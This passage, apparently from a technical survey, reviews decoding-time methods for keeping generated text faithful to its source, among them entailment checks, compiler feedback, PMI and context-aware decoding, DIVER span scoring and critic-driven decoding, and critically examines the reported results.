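An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, so it can check an output for both omissions and additions. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) used templates to turn each fact into a simple sentence. It then tested whether the description implied each fact, to find omissions, and whether all the facts together implied the description, to find additions.

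In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The description is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the description implied the location, but only 0.04 that it implied a pub, which indicates an omission. It gave 0.11 that the facts implied the description, which indicates an addition. The omission test identifies the missing fact, but the addition test assesses the description as a whole and doesn't identify which part was added.

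The method's verdict on whether a text was correct matched that of a handwritten script for 93% of outputs on the restaurant dataset E2E. It rejected some reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price below £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly. In a decoder, such mistakes would favour candidates that copy the table's wording. Dušek and Kasner built the method for evaluation, though they suggested that a generation system could use it to filter or rerank outputs. They warned that the omission test only makes sense if the text has to express every fact, or if the task specifies which facts to include.

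The entailment model was not trained on descriptions of data. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) instead trains a classifier for the task. Later work uses trained critics to apply this approach to individual words.

### Matching fields by rule

Rules can replace a model's estimate if the generator is predictable enough. Moryossef and colleagues' system first makes a plan that fixes the order of the facts and their division into sentences. By construction, the plan contains exactly the input facts. A neural model then writes each sentence and copies the names from the plan, so the program can locate every name.

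The check compares the order of names in each candidate sentence with that in the plan, and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to make them match. The system keeps the closest of five candidates and breaks ties by the model's probability. For familiar names and relations, the top candidate matched exactly in 98.5% of cases, and at least one of the five did in 99.8%. For unfamiliar ones, the figures were 58.1% and 72.3%. If no candidate matched, the system tried another plan.

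Moryossef and colleagues checked 440 facts by hand and compared the results with their earlier system, which had no such check:

| | Earlier system | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly expressed | 417 | 426 |
| Omitted | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | 17 | 14 |
| Invented or repeated | 3 | 0 |

The check eliminated omitted and invented facts but left most of the wrong facts. It compares only names and their order, so it gives the same result for "Anna was born in Oslo" and "Anna died in Oslo".

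Rules also work best on formulaic text. Dušek and Kasner compared several checkers with expert annotations of restaurant descriptions. On outputs from TGen, an older generator, two handwritten checkers were each 99.5% accurate and the entailment method was 97.8% accurate. On descriptions written by people, accuracy fell to 68.5% and 82% for the handwritten checkers and to 60% for the entailment method. Current language models vary their wording more than TGen did, so the accuracy of such checkers today would probably be closer to the lower figures.

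### Running code

The Python programs in the study by Eida and colleagues count table rows exactly, but they can be based on a misreading of the statement. Language models wrote each program from the statement and the column headings, without the cell values.

The programs accepted 39 of the roughly 477 statements that people judged false, or about 8%, and rejected about 9% of the true ones. Accepting a false statement is worse for a decoder because it puts an error in the text, while rejecting a true one does little harm if another good candidate remains. Eida and colleagues ran the programs only on finished statements, so their study doesn't show how well such a check would guide decoding.

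Translation between programming languages does allow exact checks during decoding. In *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues translated C into Rust and JavaScript into TypeScript with the following procedure:

1. The model writes up to the end of a statement, block or function.
2. A control program puts the unfinished code into a form that the compiler or type checker can process, and runs the check.
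3. If the code passes, the control program keeps it and the model continues.
4. If it fails, the control program deletes the last statement, adds the error message to the prompt and lets the model try again. If the same error keeps coming back, it deletes the whole enclosing block or function.

Deleting more than one statement is useful because the cause of an error can be well before the line where the compiler reports it. In Rust, for example, passing a value to a function can make that value unavailable afterwards. The compiler reports the error at the later line that uses the value again, but the fix may belong in the earlier line.

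The baseline wrote a complete program, received the error messages and tried again, within the same limit on generated tokens. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, checking during decoding raised the share of Rust translations that compiled from 72.3% to 82.0% and the share of TypeScript translations that passed from 33.3% to 46.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 92% to 97% on Rust and from 57% to 66% on TypeScript. Repairing errors helped, as well as detecting them early. On 100 of the C programs, the full method reached 85%, while a version that restarted at the first error reached 70%.

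However, the compiler doesn't compare the Rust program with the C program, so a translation that prints the wrong answer can still compile. When Zhou and colleagues ran the finished programs on the same inputs as the originals, 8.3% of the translations with the check passed every test, compared with 9.3% for the baseline, a difference well within chance. The check made more programs valid Rust, but there is no sign that it made more of them faithful to the source. Running the tests during decoding would check faithfulness more directly, but Zhou and colleagues used them only for the final evaluation. Translation between human languages has no comparable exact test, because sentences can't be run to produce outputs for comparison.

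### Signals from the generating model

Some checks use numbers that the generating model computes anyway. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, started from attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the source contributes to the next word. They gave each word a confidence score:

confidence = A + (1 − A) × P

A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the source influenced the word. P is the word's probability under a separate language model that has learned stock phrasing and makes little use of the source. With invented values, "born" might have A = 0.3 and P = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.93. "Attorney", with A = 0.3 and P = 0.02, would get 0.31. If the table had strongly influenced the choice of "attorney", with A = 0.8, its confidence would be 0.80. The decoder multiplies each word's probability by a power of its confidence,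 so low-confidence words become less likely.

One of their tables gives Frank Lino's birth details and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The ordinary model called him a criminal defense attorney, but he was a captain in the Bonanno crime family. The model with confidence scores wrote only that he "is an American", which is faithful but not very informative.

Human annotators judged 500 descriptions from each model. The share they considered faithful rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, while coverage of the table fell slightly, from 39.4% to 37.8%. Average length also fell, from 19.1 to 17.0 words, so part of the improvement may come from writing less. Annotators accepted information found in either the table or the human-written reference, a looser standard than faithfulness to the table alone.

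Much of the gain came from training. Tian and colleagues changed the model's attention mechanism and trained it to skip words that the source did not seem to support. Precision on their automatic measure, which compares the output with both the table and the reference, rose from 77.6 to 79.5. With ordinary training, the adjustment during decoding raised precision to 78.3, about a third of the full gain.

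High attention to the source also doesn't guarantee that the output agrees with it. A model can attend to the age field and still write 54 instead of 45, and a score for the words in the output can't detect a field that the output leaves out. More recently, *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) combined attention with the model's uncertainty to guide large language models towards retrieved text.

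#### Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, used the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They trained small classifiers to estimate from these numbers whether the model had just made an error. The training data came from the model's own right and wrong answers to factual questions. Decoding then works as follows:

1. The model generates text greedily, and the classifiers give each token an error probability.
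2. If any of the last ten tokens has an error probability above 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens.
3. Beam search produces five possible continuations of 20 tokens each.
4. The program keeps the continuation with the highest total score and returns to greedy decoding.

Each token in a continuation contributes

log(probability of the token) − 0.1 × log(error probability)

Lowering a token's error probability from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.22 to the score, the same as making the token about 25% more probable. The penalty therefore mostly affects the choice between continuations that already have similar scores.

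The program checks for possible errors after they occur because they are easier to recognise then. On SciQ, a set of science questions, classifiers that used only the state before the answer scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the answer included, they scored 0.87.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets and on writing biographies, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares greedy decoding with their method on three of the five tests:

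| Model | TruthfulQA (truthful × informative) | SciQ | Factual precision of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.9 → 48.4 | 59.8 → 61.8 | 32.6 → 33.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7 → 52.3 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 35.9 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.4 → 28.9 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 25.6 → 28.1 |

Apart from one large gain for the oldest model, the improvements are small, but checking adds little time. Generation took about 5% longer with no rollbacks and about 20% longer with ten. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own text made generation take more than five times as long.

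Most of the benefit seems to depend on going back at the right place. For Llama 2, removing the error penalty lowered the TruthfulQA score only from 48.4 to 47.6. Replacing the classifiers with a rule that went back whenever the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities lowered the score to 29.2, worse than greedy decoding.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) criticizes the method for reacting only after an error. It also argues that a model may be unable to correct a wrong belief if it uses the same internal representations to detect and correct errors. *Token-Guard* (2026) uses hidden states to score candidate tokens before accepting them.

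Guo and colleagues did not test their method on translation or table descriptions, and it may not transfer unchanged. They trained their classifiers to judge factuality, not faithfulness to a source. If a table wrongly dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, the classifiers might reject the faithful description in favour of one with the correct date, 1620. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on the model's existing knowledge and works poorly on recent information, which tables often contain. Classifiers for translation or table descriptions would probably need training examples labelled by agreement with a source.

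## Checking short spans by how well they predict the source

The classifiers that Guo and colleagues used need labelled examples. A recovery check doesn't, because the model that writes the output can also estimate how probable the source is, given that output. Checking complete outputs is too late if all the candidates share an error, but checking after every word is too early, because a word such as "located" gives almost no information about the source. *DIVER* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) checks short spans instead. When the model has several likely next words, the method extends each one into a span and measures how much that span raises the probability of the source.

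### Pointwise mutual information

The quantity behind DIVER is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two things go together. For a source x and a piece of text y,

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

If x and y were unrelated, the probability of seeing both would be p(x) × p(y), and the PMI would be log 1, or 0. A positive value means that they occur together more often than chance would predict. The joint probability p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y | x) and also p(y) × p(x | y), so there are two ways to calculate PMI:

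PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

PMI(x, y) = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

The upper formula compares the probability of the text with and without the source. Two earlier methods apply it one word at a time. DIVER uses the lower formula, which compares the probability of the source with and without the text. The two formulas would give the same result if the probabilities were exact, but a language model's estimates give different results, so the choice matters.

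### Comparing the model with and without the source

In work on summaries, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in its training data. Their remedy subtracts a word's log-probability under a second language model that doesn't see the article. Doing this at every step cost 3.13% of the ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. They therefore made the subtraction conditional:

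score(y) = log p(y | x, prefix) − λ × log p(y | prefix), if the entropy is at least τ

score(y) = log p(y | x, prefix), otherwise

The prefix is the text written so far, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next words, is high when many words have similar probabilities. To test whether entropy is linked to unfaithful text, van der Poel and colleagues used 500 summaries from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Annotators had marked details in these summaries that were missing from the articles. For the summariser BART, entropy averaged 3.12 at the start of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words.

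The effect on BART's summaries was very small. ROUGE-L stayed at 0.372, one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. With a simpler summariser, the first measure rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted the first measure more because its classifier was trained on XSum and the other's was not. That is a fair reason, but the evidence that the summaries became more faithful is still weak. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) later extended the rule to account for the article's domain.

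Context-aware decoding needs only one model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run it twice at each step, once with the source in the prompt and once without, and make each word's probability proportional to

p(y | x, prefix) × [p(y | x, prefix) / p(y | prefix)]^α

In logarithms, this is the word's ordinary log-probability plus α times its PMI with the source. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tasks where the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned.

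Take the pneumonia patient again, whose table lists "antibiotics" as the treatment. Suppose the model has written "The man is taking", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | With the table | Without the table | Weight at α = 0.5 | Weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painkillers | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| antibiotics | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.13 | 3.20 |
| amoxicillin | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 5.00 |

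Ordinary greedy decoding writes "painkillers", a common word that the table makes only slightly more likely. At α = 0.5 the decoder picks the faithful word. At α = 1 it picks "amoxicillin", because a table about pneumonia and antibiotics makes that word fifty times more likely. PMI rewards any word that the source makes more likely, including plausible details that the source doesn't contain. Most of the errors that current models still make on short lists of facts are of this kind, so a stronger adjustment could make them worse.

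In published tests on models in use in 2023, context-aware decoding helped LLaMA-30B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, much more than FLAN-T5 XXL, which had. LLaMA-30B's FactKB score rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum and from 76.8 to 87.8 on a second news dataset. Its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, where the document gives a deliberately altered answer that the model should repeat. FLAN-T5 XXL's FactKB score rose from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum, and its accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the same kind of question with unaltered documents, FLAN-T5 XXL's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

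The summary baseline was also fairly easy to beat. Shi and colleagues compared their method with random sampling from the more likely words. Raising a probability to a power above 1 makes sampling favor the most likely words more strongly, even if the second run of the model contributes nothing useful, so some of the improvement may have come from this effect alone.

Later studies found smaller gains. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding averaged 40.5 on three question-answering sets, compared with 37.9 for greedy decoding. Most of the difference came from NQ-Swap, where the score rose from 26.3 to 31.9. When Duong and colleagues applied context-aware and PMI decoding to models they had already trained to describe tables, faithfulness scores barely changed.

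### How DIVER chooses a span

Lu and colleagues start from an ideal that they can't compute. They would like to choose each word by its log-probability plus the PMI between the source and the whole finished output. That PMI splits into two parts:

PMI(x, output) = PMI(x, prefix) + PMI(x, rest of the output | prefix)

The prefix is the same for every candidate, so the first part can't affect the choice. The second part depends on text that doesn't exist yet, and finishing the output for every candidate at every step would be slow. DIVER therefore uses the next few tokens in place of the rest:

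score(span) = log p(first token | x, prefix) + log p(x | prefix, span) − log p(x | prefix)

The last two terms are the PMI between the source and the span, given the prefix. The procedure has five steps:

1. At each position, the program keeps every next token whose probability is at least γ times that of the most likely token. If only one token qualifies, the model writes it and moves on. If several do, the position is a divergence point.
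2. The model continues from each of these tokens until it reaches another divergence point.
3. The program cuts all the continuations to the same length. The left rule ends them just before the earliest of the new divergence points, and the right rule just before the latest.
4. A reversed prompt gives the model the unfinished output followed by the source. For a restaurant description, the instruction is to extract the main components from the sentence, and for a translation it is to translate back. The model doesn't generate anything here. The program reads off the probability of each token of the real source and adds up the logarithms, once with the span and once without it.
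5. The program adds the log-probability of the span's first token, keeps the span with the highest total, and resumes decoding after it. For tasks that call for variety, it samples a span instead.

Lu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 for translation and 0.3 for everything else. A lower γ lets more words through and so triggers more checks.

#### A worked choice

One restaurant in the E2E dataset has this entry:

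| Name | Type | Food | Price | Area | Family friendly | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Punter | pub | English | high | riverside | yes | Raja Indian Cuisine |

Suppose the model has written "The Punter is a riverside pub" and gives "serving" a probability of 0.5, "near" 0.2 and "with" 0.1 as the next word. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token. If γ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which excludes "with".

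After "serving", the model's prediction for the next word is split between "expensive" and "English". After "near", the model predicts "Raja Indian Cuisine" with high confidence and is uncertain only about what follows. The left rule therefore compares the single words "serving" and "near", while the right rule compares two four-word spans.

Before the span, the reversed prompt gives a probability of 0.2 to English food, 0.4 to a high price and 0.001 to Raja Indian Cuisine, since a name is hard to guess. "Near" alone raises the name's probability to 0.002, and the full name raises it to 0.9. "Serving expensive English food" raises the probability of English food to 0.95 and that of a high price to 0.9. The probabilities of the other fields don't change.

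| Rule | Span | Log-probability of first word | Gain for the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | serving | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| Left | near | −1.61 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Right | serving expensive English food | −0.69 | 2.37 | 1.68 |
| Right | near Raja Indian Cuisine | −1.61 | 6.80 | 5.19 |

The left rule picks "serving" and the right rule picks "near Raja Indian Cuisine". A description that begins with the food could still mention the neighbouring restaurant later, but a model that tends to stop early may omit it. But the right rule's longer spans can contain unchecked choices, such as "expensive" instead of "English" after "serving".

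#### What the score favours

The term log p(x | prefix) is the same for every span at a given point, so subtracting it doesn't change which span DIVER chooses. DIVER therefore chooses the same span as a noisy-channel score that gives the backward likelihood a weight of 1. The subtraction only makes the score easier to read, as a gain.

The backward likelihood also tends to dominate, so it settles most close calls between candidate words. A word is considered only if it is at least γ times as likely as the most likely word, so the log-probabilities of the first words differ by at most log(1/γ), which is 1.20 when γ is 0.3 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The gain in backward likelihood has no such limit, and one rare name can outweigh everything else, as it does in the table. Lu and colleagues also leave out the probability of the words after the first, because they argue that including it would blur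 the difference the first word makes.

Like other recovery checks, DIVER is therefore better suited to preventing omissions than additions.

### Results with Llama 2

Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They compared DIVER with greedy decoding and with context-aware decoding at α = 0.5. The DIVER figures here use the right rule:

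| Test | 7B greedy | 7B context-aware | 7B DIVER | 13B greedy | 13B context-aware | 13B DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 57.86 | 56.18 | 58.60 | 59.58 | 59.85 | 60.32 |
| German–English | 56.32 | 55.65 | 57.23 | 59.07 | 58.92 | 59.16 |
| Bulgarian–English | 51.13 | 50.91 | 51.72 | 54.24 | 54.56 | 54.82 |
| Chinese–English | 39.14 | 38.94 | 40.77 | 41.75 | 42.04 | 42.69 |
| Arabic–English | 25.43 | 27.10 | 29.71 | 30.27 | 32.68 | 34.15 |
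| E2E | 30.75 | 34.60 | 42.52 | 34.57 | 39.08 | 48.87 |

DIVER has the best score in every row. Its gain in translation is largest where the model was weakest, at 4.28 points for Arabic with the smaller model. The gain is only 0.09 points for German with the larger model. The left rule scored slightly higher than the right rule on French and Bulgarian with the 7B model, and slightly lower on most other tests.

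These numbers all measure similarity to a reference, not faithfulness to the source. The translation figure is an average of BLEU, a trained score called BLEURT, and 100 minus the translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. The E2E figure averages four scores that compare the output with human-written descriptions. A description that mentions more of the fields will usually share more words with the reference, so the E2E gain may well reflect fewer omissions, but it could equally reflect wording closer to the reference. Lu and colleagues attribute the size of the gain to how little the E2E references vary in wording.

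Their results on another test, CommonGen, give some reason for caution. The task is to write a sentence that contains a given set of words, and its reference sentences vary more. The 7B model's score changed little, from 38.22 to 38.13 with the right rule and to 38.61 with the left, even though a check that rewards recovery of the input ought to help on this task too. The 13B model gained about one point.

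Beam search, which doesn't check the source, also achieves much of the E2E improvement. It raised the 7B model's score from 30.75 to 37.52, which is 58% of DIVER's gain. On Chinese–English it reached 39.76, or 38% of DIVER's gain, and on code generation it solved 49.8% of problems, compared with 48.7% for DIVER. Using greedy decoding as the baseline therefore favors DIVER, and the fairer figure for what the PMI check adds on E2E is about 5 points instead of nearly 12. Lu and colleagues applied DIVER to greedy decoding and sampling, so their results don't show whether it would improve beam search.

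The Arabic result is uncertain because the right rule scores 29.71 in the main results but 28.15 in the speed comparison, for what should be the same configuration. The lower figure looks like a copying mistake, since it is the left rule's score in the main results. The right rule's gain over greedy decoding is 4.28 points if 29.71 is correct and 2.72 if 28.15 is.

### What human judges preferred

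A small human study provides more direct evidence, using 128 random examples each from Chinese–English translation and E2E. For translation, annotators chose the most faithful output from candidates that included greedy decoding, beam search and DIVER. They picked DIVER for 46 of the 128 examples (35.94%), more often than greedy decoding or beam search.

The 95% confidence interval for DIVER's share of the votes runs from about 28% to 45%. An even three-way split would give each method 33%, so the result is compatible with annotators having no preference. If annotators had only these three options and picked one winner for every example, the other two methods shared 82 votes. The runner-up then had at least 41, so DIVER led by at most five.

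The E2E result is stronger. Annotators compared DIVER's description with one other method's at a time, and in most of the comparisons DIVER won between 48.44% and 62.50% of cases, or 62 to 80 out of 128. At the lower end, the remaining 66 cases were ties or losses. At the upper end, the confidence interval is about 54% to 71%, so DIVER probably wins more than half the time against the weaker methods.

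Lu and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part, how well they agreed, or what instructions they had, so it is unclear whether annotators counted a description as unfaithful if it left out a field. They also didn't count additions and omissions separately. If annotators penalised omissions, DIVER could win on completeness alone while adding just as many unsupported details as greedy decoding.

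The descriptions of a pub called The Punter illustrate what annotators may have seen. Greedy decoding and context-aware decoding produced the same sentence, which described a riverside pub with "high-quality English food in a family-friendly atmosphere" but omitted its location near Raja Indian Cuisine. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a much weaker model, added that the pub "does not cater to families", which contradicts both the table and the first half of its own sentence. DIVER's description included the location.

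Lu and colleagues present this as a case of avoiding an omission, but DIVER also avoided an addition. The table lists a high price and has no field for quality, so "high-quality" adds a claim and loses the price, while DIVER wrote "high-priced". A recovery check can catch this kind of addition because it appears in place of a value from the table.

### Why spans work better than single words

A check that scores only the next word can favor the wrong one, so it has to look a few words ahead. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the correct translation is "Lily and Mary thought it was very safe here." After "Lily", the model can continue with "thought" or "and". "Thought" raises the source's probability more because it corresponds to a word in the source, but choosing it leaves out Mary. Choosing "and" leads to "and Mary thought", which includes both Mary and the verb.

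To measure how much this matters, Lu and colleagues built a version of DIVER that checks single tokens. They also tested an earlier method that adds the backward likelihood at every step of a search, again one token at a time. All the figures are for the 7B model:

| Method | E2E | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 30.75 | 39.14 |
| Beam search | 37.52 | 39.76 |
| Backward likelihood at every token | 39.95 | 39.33 |
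| DIVER, single tokens | 41.25 | 39.96 |
| DIVER, spans | 42.52 | 40.77 |

Checking single tokens gives 89% of the full gain on E2E but only half on Chinese–English. This may be because restaurant fields are short and one word, such as "riverside" or "English", is enough to identify a field, while in translation a word's contribution depends more on what follows it. Under the right rule, spans averaged about 4 tokens on E2E and 14.9 in code generation, where some reached 60.

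The single-token version also allows a closer comparison with context-aware decoding. Both score a word by its log-probability plus its PMI with the source, and with exact probabilities and α = 1 they would rank candidates identically. On E2E, the single-token version of DIVER scored 41.25 and context-aware decoding scored 34.60. Part of that gap may come from the weight on PMI, since Lu and colleagues ran context-aware decoding at α = 0.5 while DIVER in effect uses 1. The rest would have to come from restricting the check to divergence points, or from estimating PMI by how well a candidate predicts the source instead of by removing the source from the input.

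Removing the source seems particularly ill-suited to translation. With the 7B model, context-aware decoding scored below greedy decoding in four of the five language pairs. A model told to translate but given no sentence can't make a sensible prediction, so comparing against its output may be of little use in decoding. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) instead uses contrast to reduce the influence of the words already written, which can draw a model away from the source. It also adjusts the model's attention and training. The combined approach markedly improved results on test sets built around unfaithful translations.

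### Speed

DIVER runs its check only at divergence points, but each check means scoring the entire source once for every candidate span. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at every step. The speeds for Llama 2 were:

| Method | 7B, tokens per second | Relative to ordinary decoding | 13B, relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 38.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 20.08 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
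| DIVER | 24.49 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DIVER with a 1.1B checker | 32.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the bottom row, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, scores the source while the large model still writes the text. This recovers more than half of the lost speed and barely lowers quality in most tests. On E2E the 7B model's score fell only from 42.52 to 42.19, and on summaries of chat conversations it rose slightly. The exception was Arabic, where using TinyLlama with the 13B model lowered the score from 34.15 to 32.53, losing about 40% of the gain over greedy decoding. TinyLlama probably handles Arabic too poorly to measure reliably how well an English phrase predicts an Arabic one.

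These speeds may not carry over to other tasks, because they depend on the number of divergence points and the length of the source. Lu and colleagues found fewer divergence points per example in translation and code than in stories and summaries. A restaurant entry has a few dozen tokens to score, whereas a news article can have a thousand.

### Later tests

Lu and colleagues also tried DIVER on E2E with Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and scores improved for all three. An outside comparison was less favourable. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, used DIVER as a baseline for their own decoding method. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether outputs were truthful, with 1,000 examples from each dataset:

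| Task | Model | Greedy | DIVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Questions with a document (NQ) | Qwen2.5 14B | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Questions with an altered document (NQ-Swap) | Qwen2.5 14B | 58.6% | 57.1% |

DIVER did worse than greedy decoding on all four. Three of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the five-point drop on XSum probably isn't. XSum summaries have to compress an article into one sentence. A check that rewards recovering as much of the article as possible may push the model to cram in details and get some of them wrong.

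Lu and colleagues reported that DIVER raised ROUGE scores on the chat summaries. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also found higher scores on the same dataset, with ROUGE-L rising from 0.303 to 0.314, but the share of truthful summaries didn't rise. DIVER could also have raised scores on E2E and in translation without making the outputs more faithful, since Lu and colleagues reported only reference-based scores there, apart from the small human study.

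This comparison deserves limited weight because researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Lu and colleagues also had not released their code when they published their paper, so the two implementations may differ. The reported speeds suggest that they do. Subbalakshmi and colleagues measured DIVER at 82.4 milliseconds per token and greedy decoding at 13.2, which makes DIVER more than six times slower, while Lu and colleagues had found it about 1.6 times slower. The comparison also did not include translation or table descriptions, so the evidence for gains on those tasks still seems to come from the original experiments.

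Newer methods have mostly gone back to comparing predictions word by word. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus to words that the source supports, and one version makes the bonus larger where the predictions with and without the source differ more. The method improved automatic faithfulness scores on summaries and question answering with several open models. *Dynamic PMI-Guided Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's predictions with those it makes after targeted changes to the input, such as changes to its context or syntax.

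A repeat of the E2E experiment today would start from a much stronger baseline than Llama 2. In the data-to-text tests by Kochelka and colleagues, the large models averaged 4.97 out of 5 for faithfulness in English, as scored by the judge Kimi K3, which leaves almost no room for a recovery check to improve them. The average fell to 4.85 in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, and scores generally fell as the number of input facts grew. A method like DIVER is now most likely to help with long inputs and less common languages, which would fit the original translation results, where Arabic gained the most.

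## Checking each word against a table with a trained classifier

DIVER does little to prevent additions. Checking whether the source supports the output targets them directly, but the usual entailment models are trained on complete sentences, and text is still unfinished during decoding. In *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, Lango and Dušek (2023) therefore trained a small classifier, which they call a critic, to estimate whether an unfinished description still fits the source facts. The decoder runs the critic before choosing each word.

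### Combining the critic with word probabilities

Let c = 1 mean that the text written so far, including the candidate word, fits the source x. The decoder needs the probability of each next word on the condition that the text fits. Bayes' rule gives

p(word | x, prefix, c = 1) = p(c = 1 | x, prefix, word) × p(word | x, prefix) / p(c = 1 | x, prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. The numerator is the critic's probability times the generator's. Because they are separate factors, researchers can train the critic without touching the generator. Lango and Dušek use logarithms and give the critic a weight λ:

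score(word) = log p(word | x, prefix) + λ × log p(c = 1 | x, prefix, word)

Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 1. Lango and Dušek used that value for OpenDialKG, a set of dialogues paired with facts, but only 0.25 for WebNLG. At 0.25 the critic has a mild influence. Here is the pneumonia patient again, after "The man is taking", with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Generator | Critic | Critic to the power 0.25 | Product |
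|---|---|---|---|---|
| painkillers | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| antibiotics | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| amoxicillin | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The critic corrects the error here because the generator gave the top two words similar probabilities. If "painkillers" had been more than about 2.1 times as likely as "antibiotics", the decoder would have chosen it despite the critic's low score.

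The decoder runs the critic only on the generator's five most likely words, since scoring the whole vocabulary would be far too slow. Widening this to 15 words hardly changed the results, which is unsurprising because the critic's weight is so low that the generator's sixth choice would seldom be picked.

The critic is also unreliable at the start of a text, where a prefix such as "The" fits almost any table. The critic's weight therefore rises in equal steps from λ/5 at the first token to λ at the fifth. This warm-up improved results for almost every critic.

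### Five ways to make wrong examples

Correct training examples are easy to find because every prefix of a human-written WebNLG description is consistent with the facts it describes. Nobody had labelled incorrect prefixes, so Lango and Dušek generated them in five ways and trained a critic classifier on each set.

One WebNLG item is about the ship A-Rosa Luna, which is 125,800 millimetres long and has an MTU Friedrichshafen engine. The human description mentions the engine and then the length. The table shows a wrong example of each kind and each critic's results on held-out examples of its own kind. F1 combines the share of a critic's detections that are right with the share of cases it detects.

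| Critic | Source of the wrong examples | Example | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (the "base" critic) | A word from another text replaces the last word | The A-Rosa operated | 96.9% | 0.970 |
| Random sentences | A word or sentence from elsewhere replaces part of the description, and every prefix from there on counts as wrong | The Cruises Luna is | 98.4% | 0.975 |
| General model | A language model that doesn't see the facts proposes the last word | The A-Rosa Luna powers | 93.1% | 0.798 |
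| Generator's words | The generator, which sees the facts, proposes the last word | The A-Rosa Luna is supplied | 92.0% | 0.718 |
| Generator's texts | The generator writes a description, and every prefix counts as wrong once it departs from the human one | The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m | 92.9% | 0.714 |

The generator was BART-base, which Lango and Dušek had trained on WebNLG. With greedy decoding, the critics had these effects:

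| Decoding | Entailment score | Outputs changed | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.841 | | 40% | 25% |
| Random words | 0.855 | 66% | 30% | 20% |
| Random sentences | 0.868 | 73% | 29% | 27% |
| General model | 0.859 | 73% | 29% | 23% |
| Generator's words | 0.834 | 49% | 37% | 26% |
| Generator's texts | 0.839 | 32% | 37% | 26% |

The entailment score covers the whole test set, and the two columns on the right come from human annotation of 100 inputs.

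### Why accurate critics barely helped

The two critics trained on the generator's own output slightly lowered the entailment score, although both were over 90% accurate on held-out examples.

The ship example suggests why. "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" is correct, but the procedure labels it as wrong because the human description starts with the engine. The generator's actual mistake is at the end of the sentence, where it names the engine "MTU Friedrichsburger". A critic can reproduce such labels accurately by learning how people tend to phrase descriptions, which doesn't help it choose faithful words. Random words are cruder, but they usually do make the text wrong.

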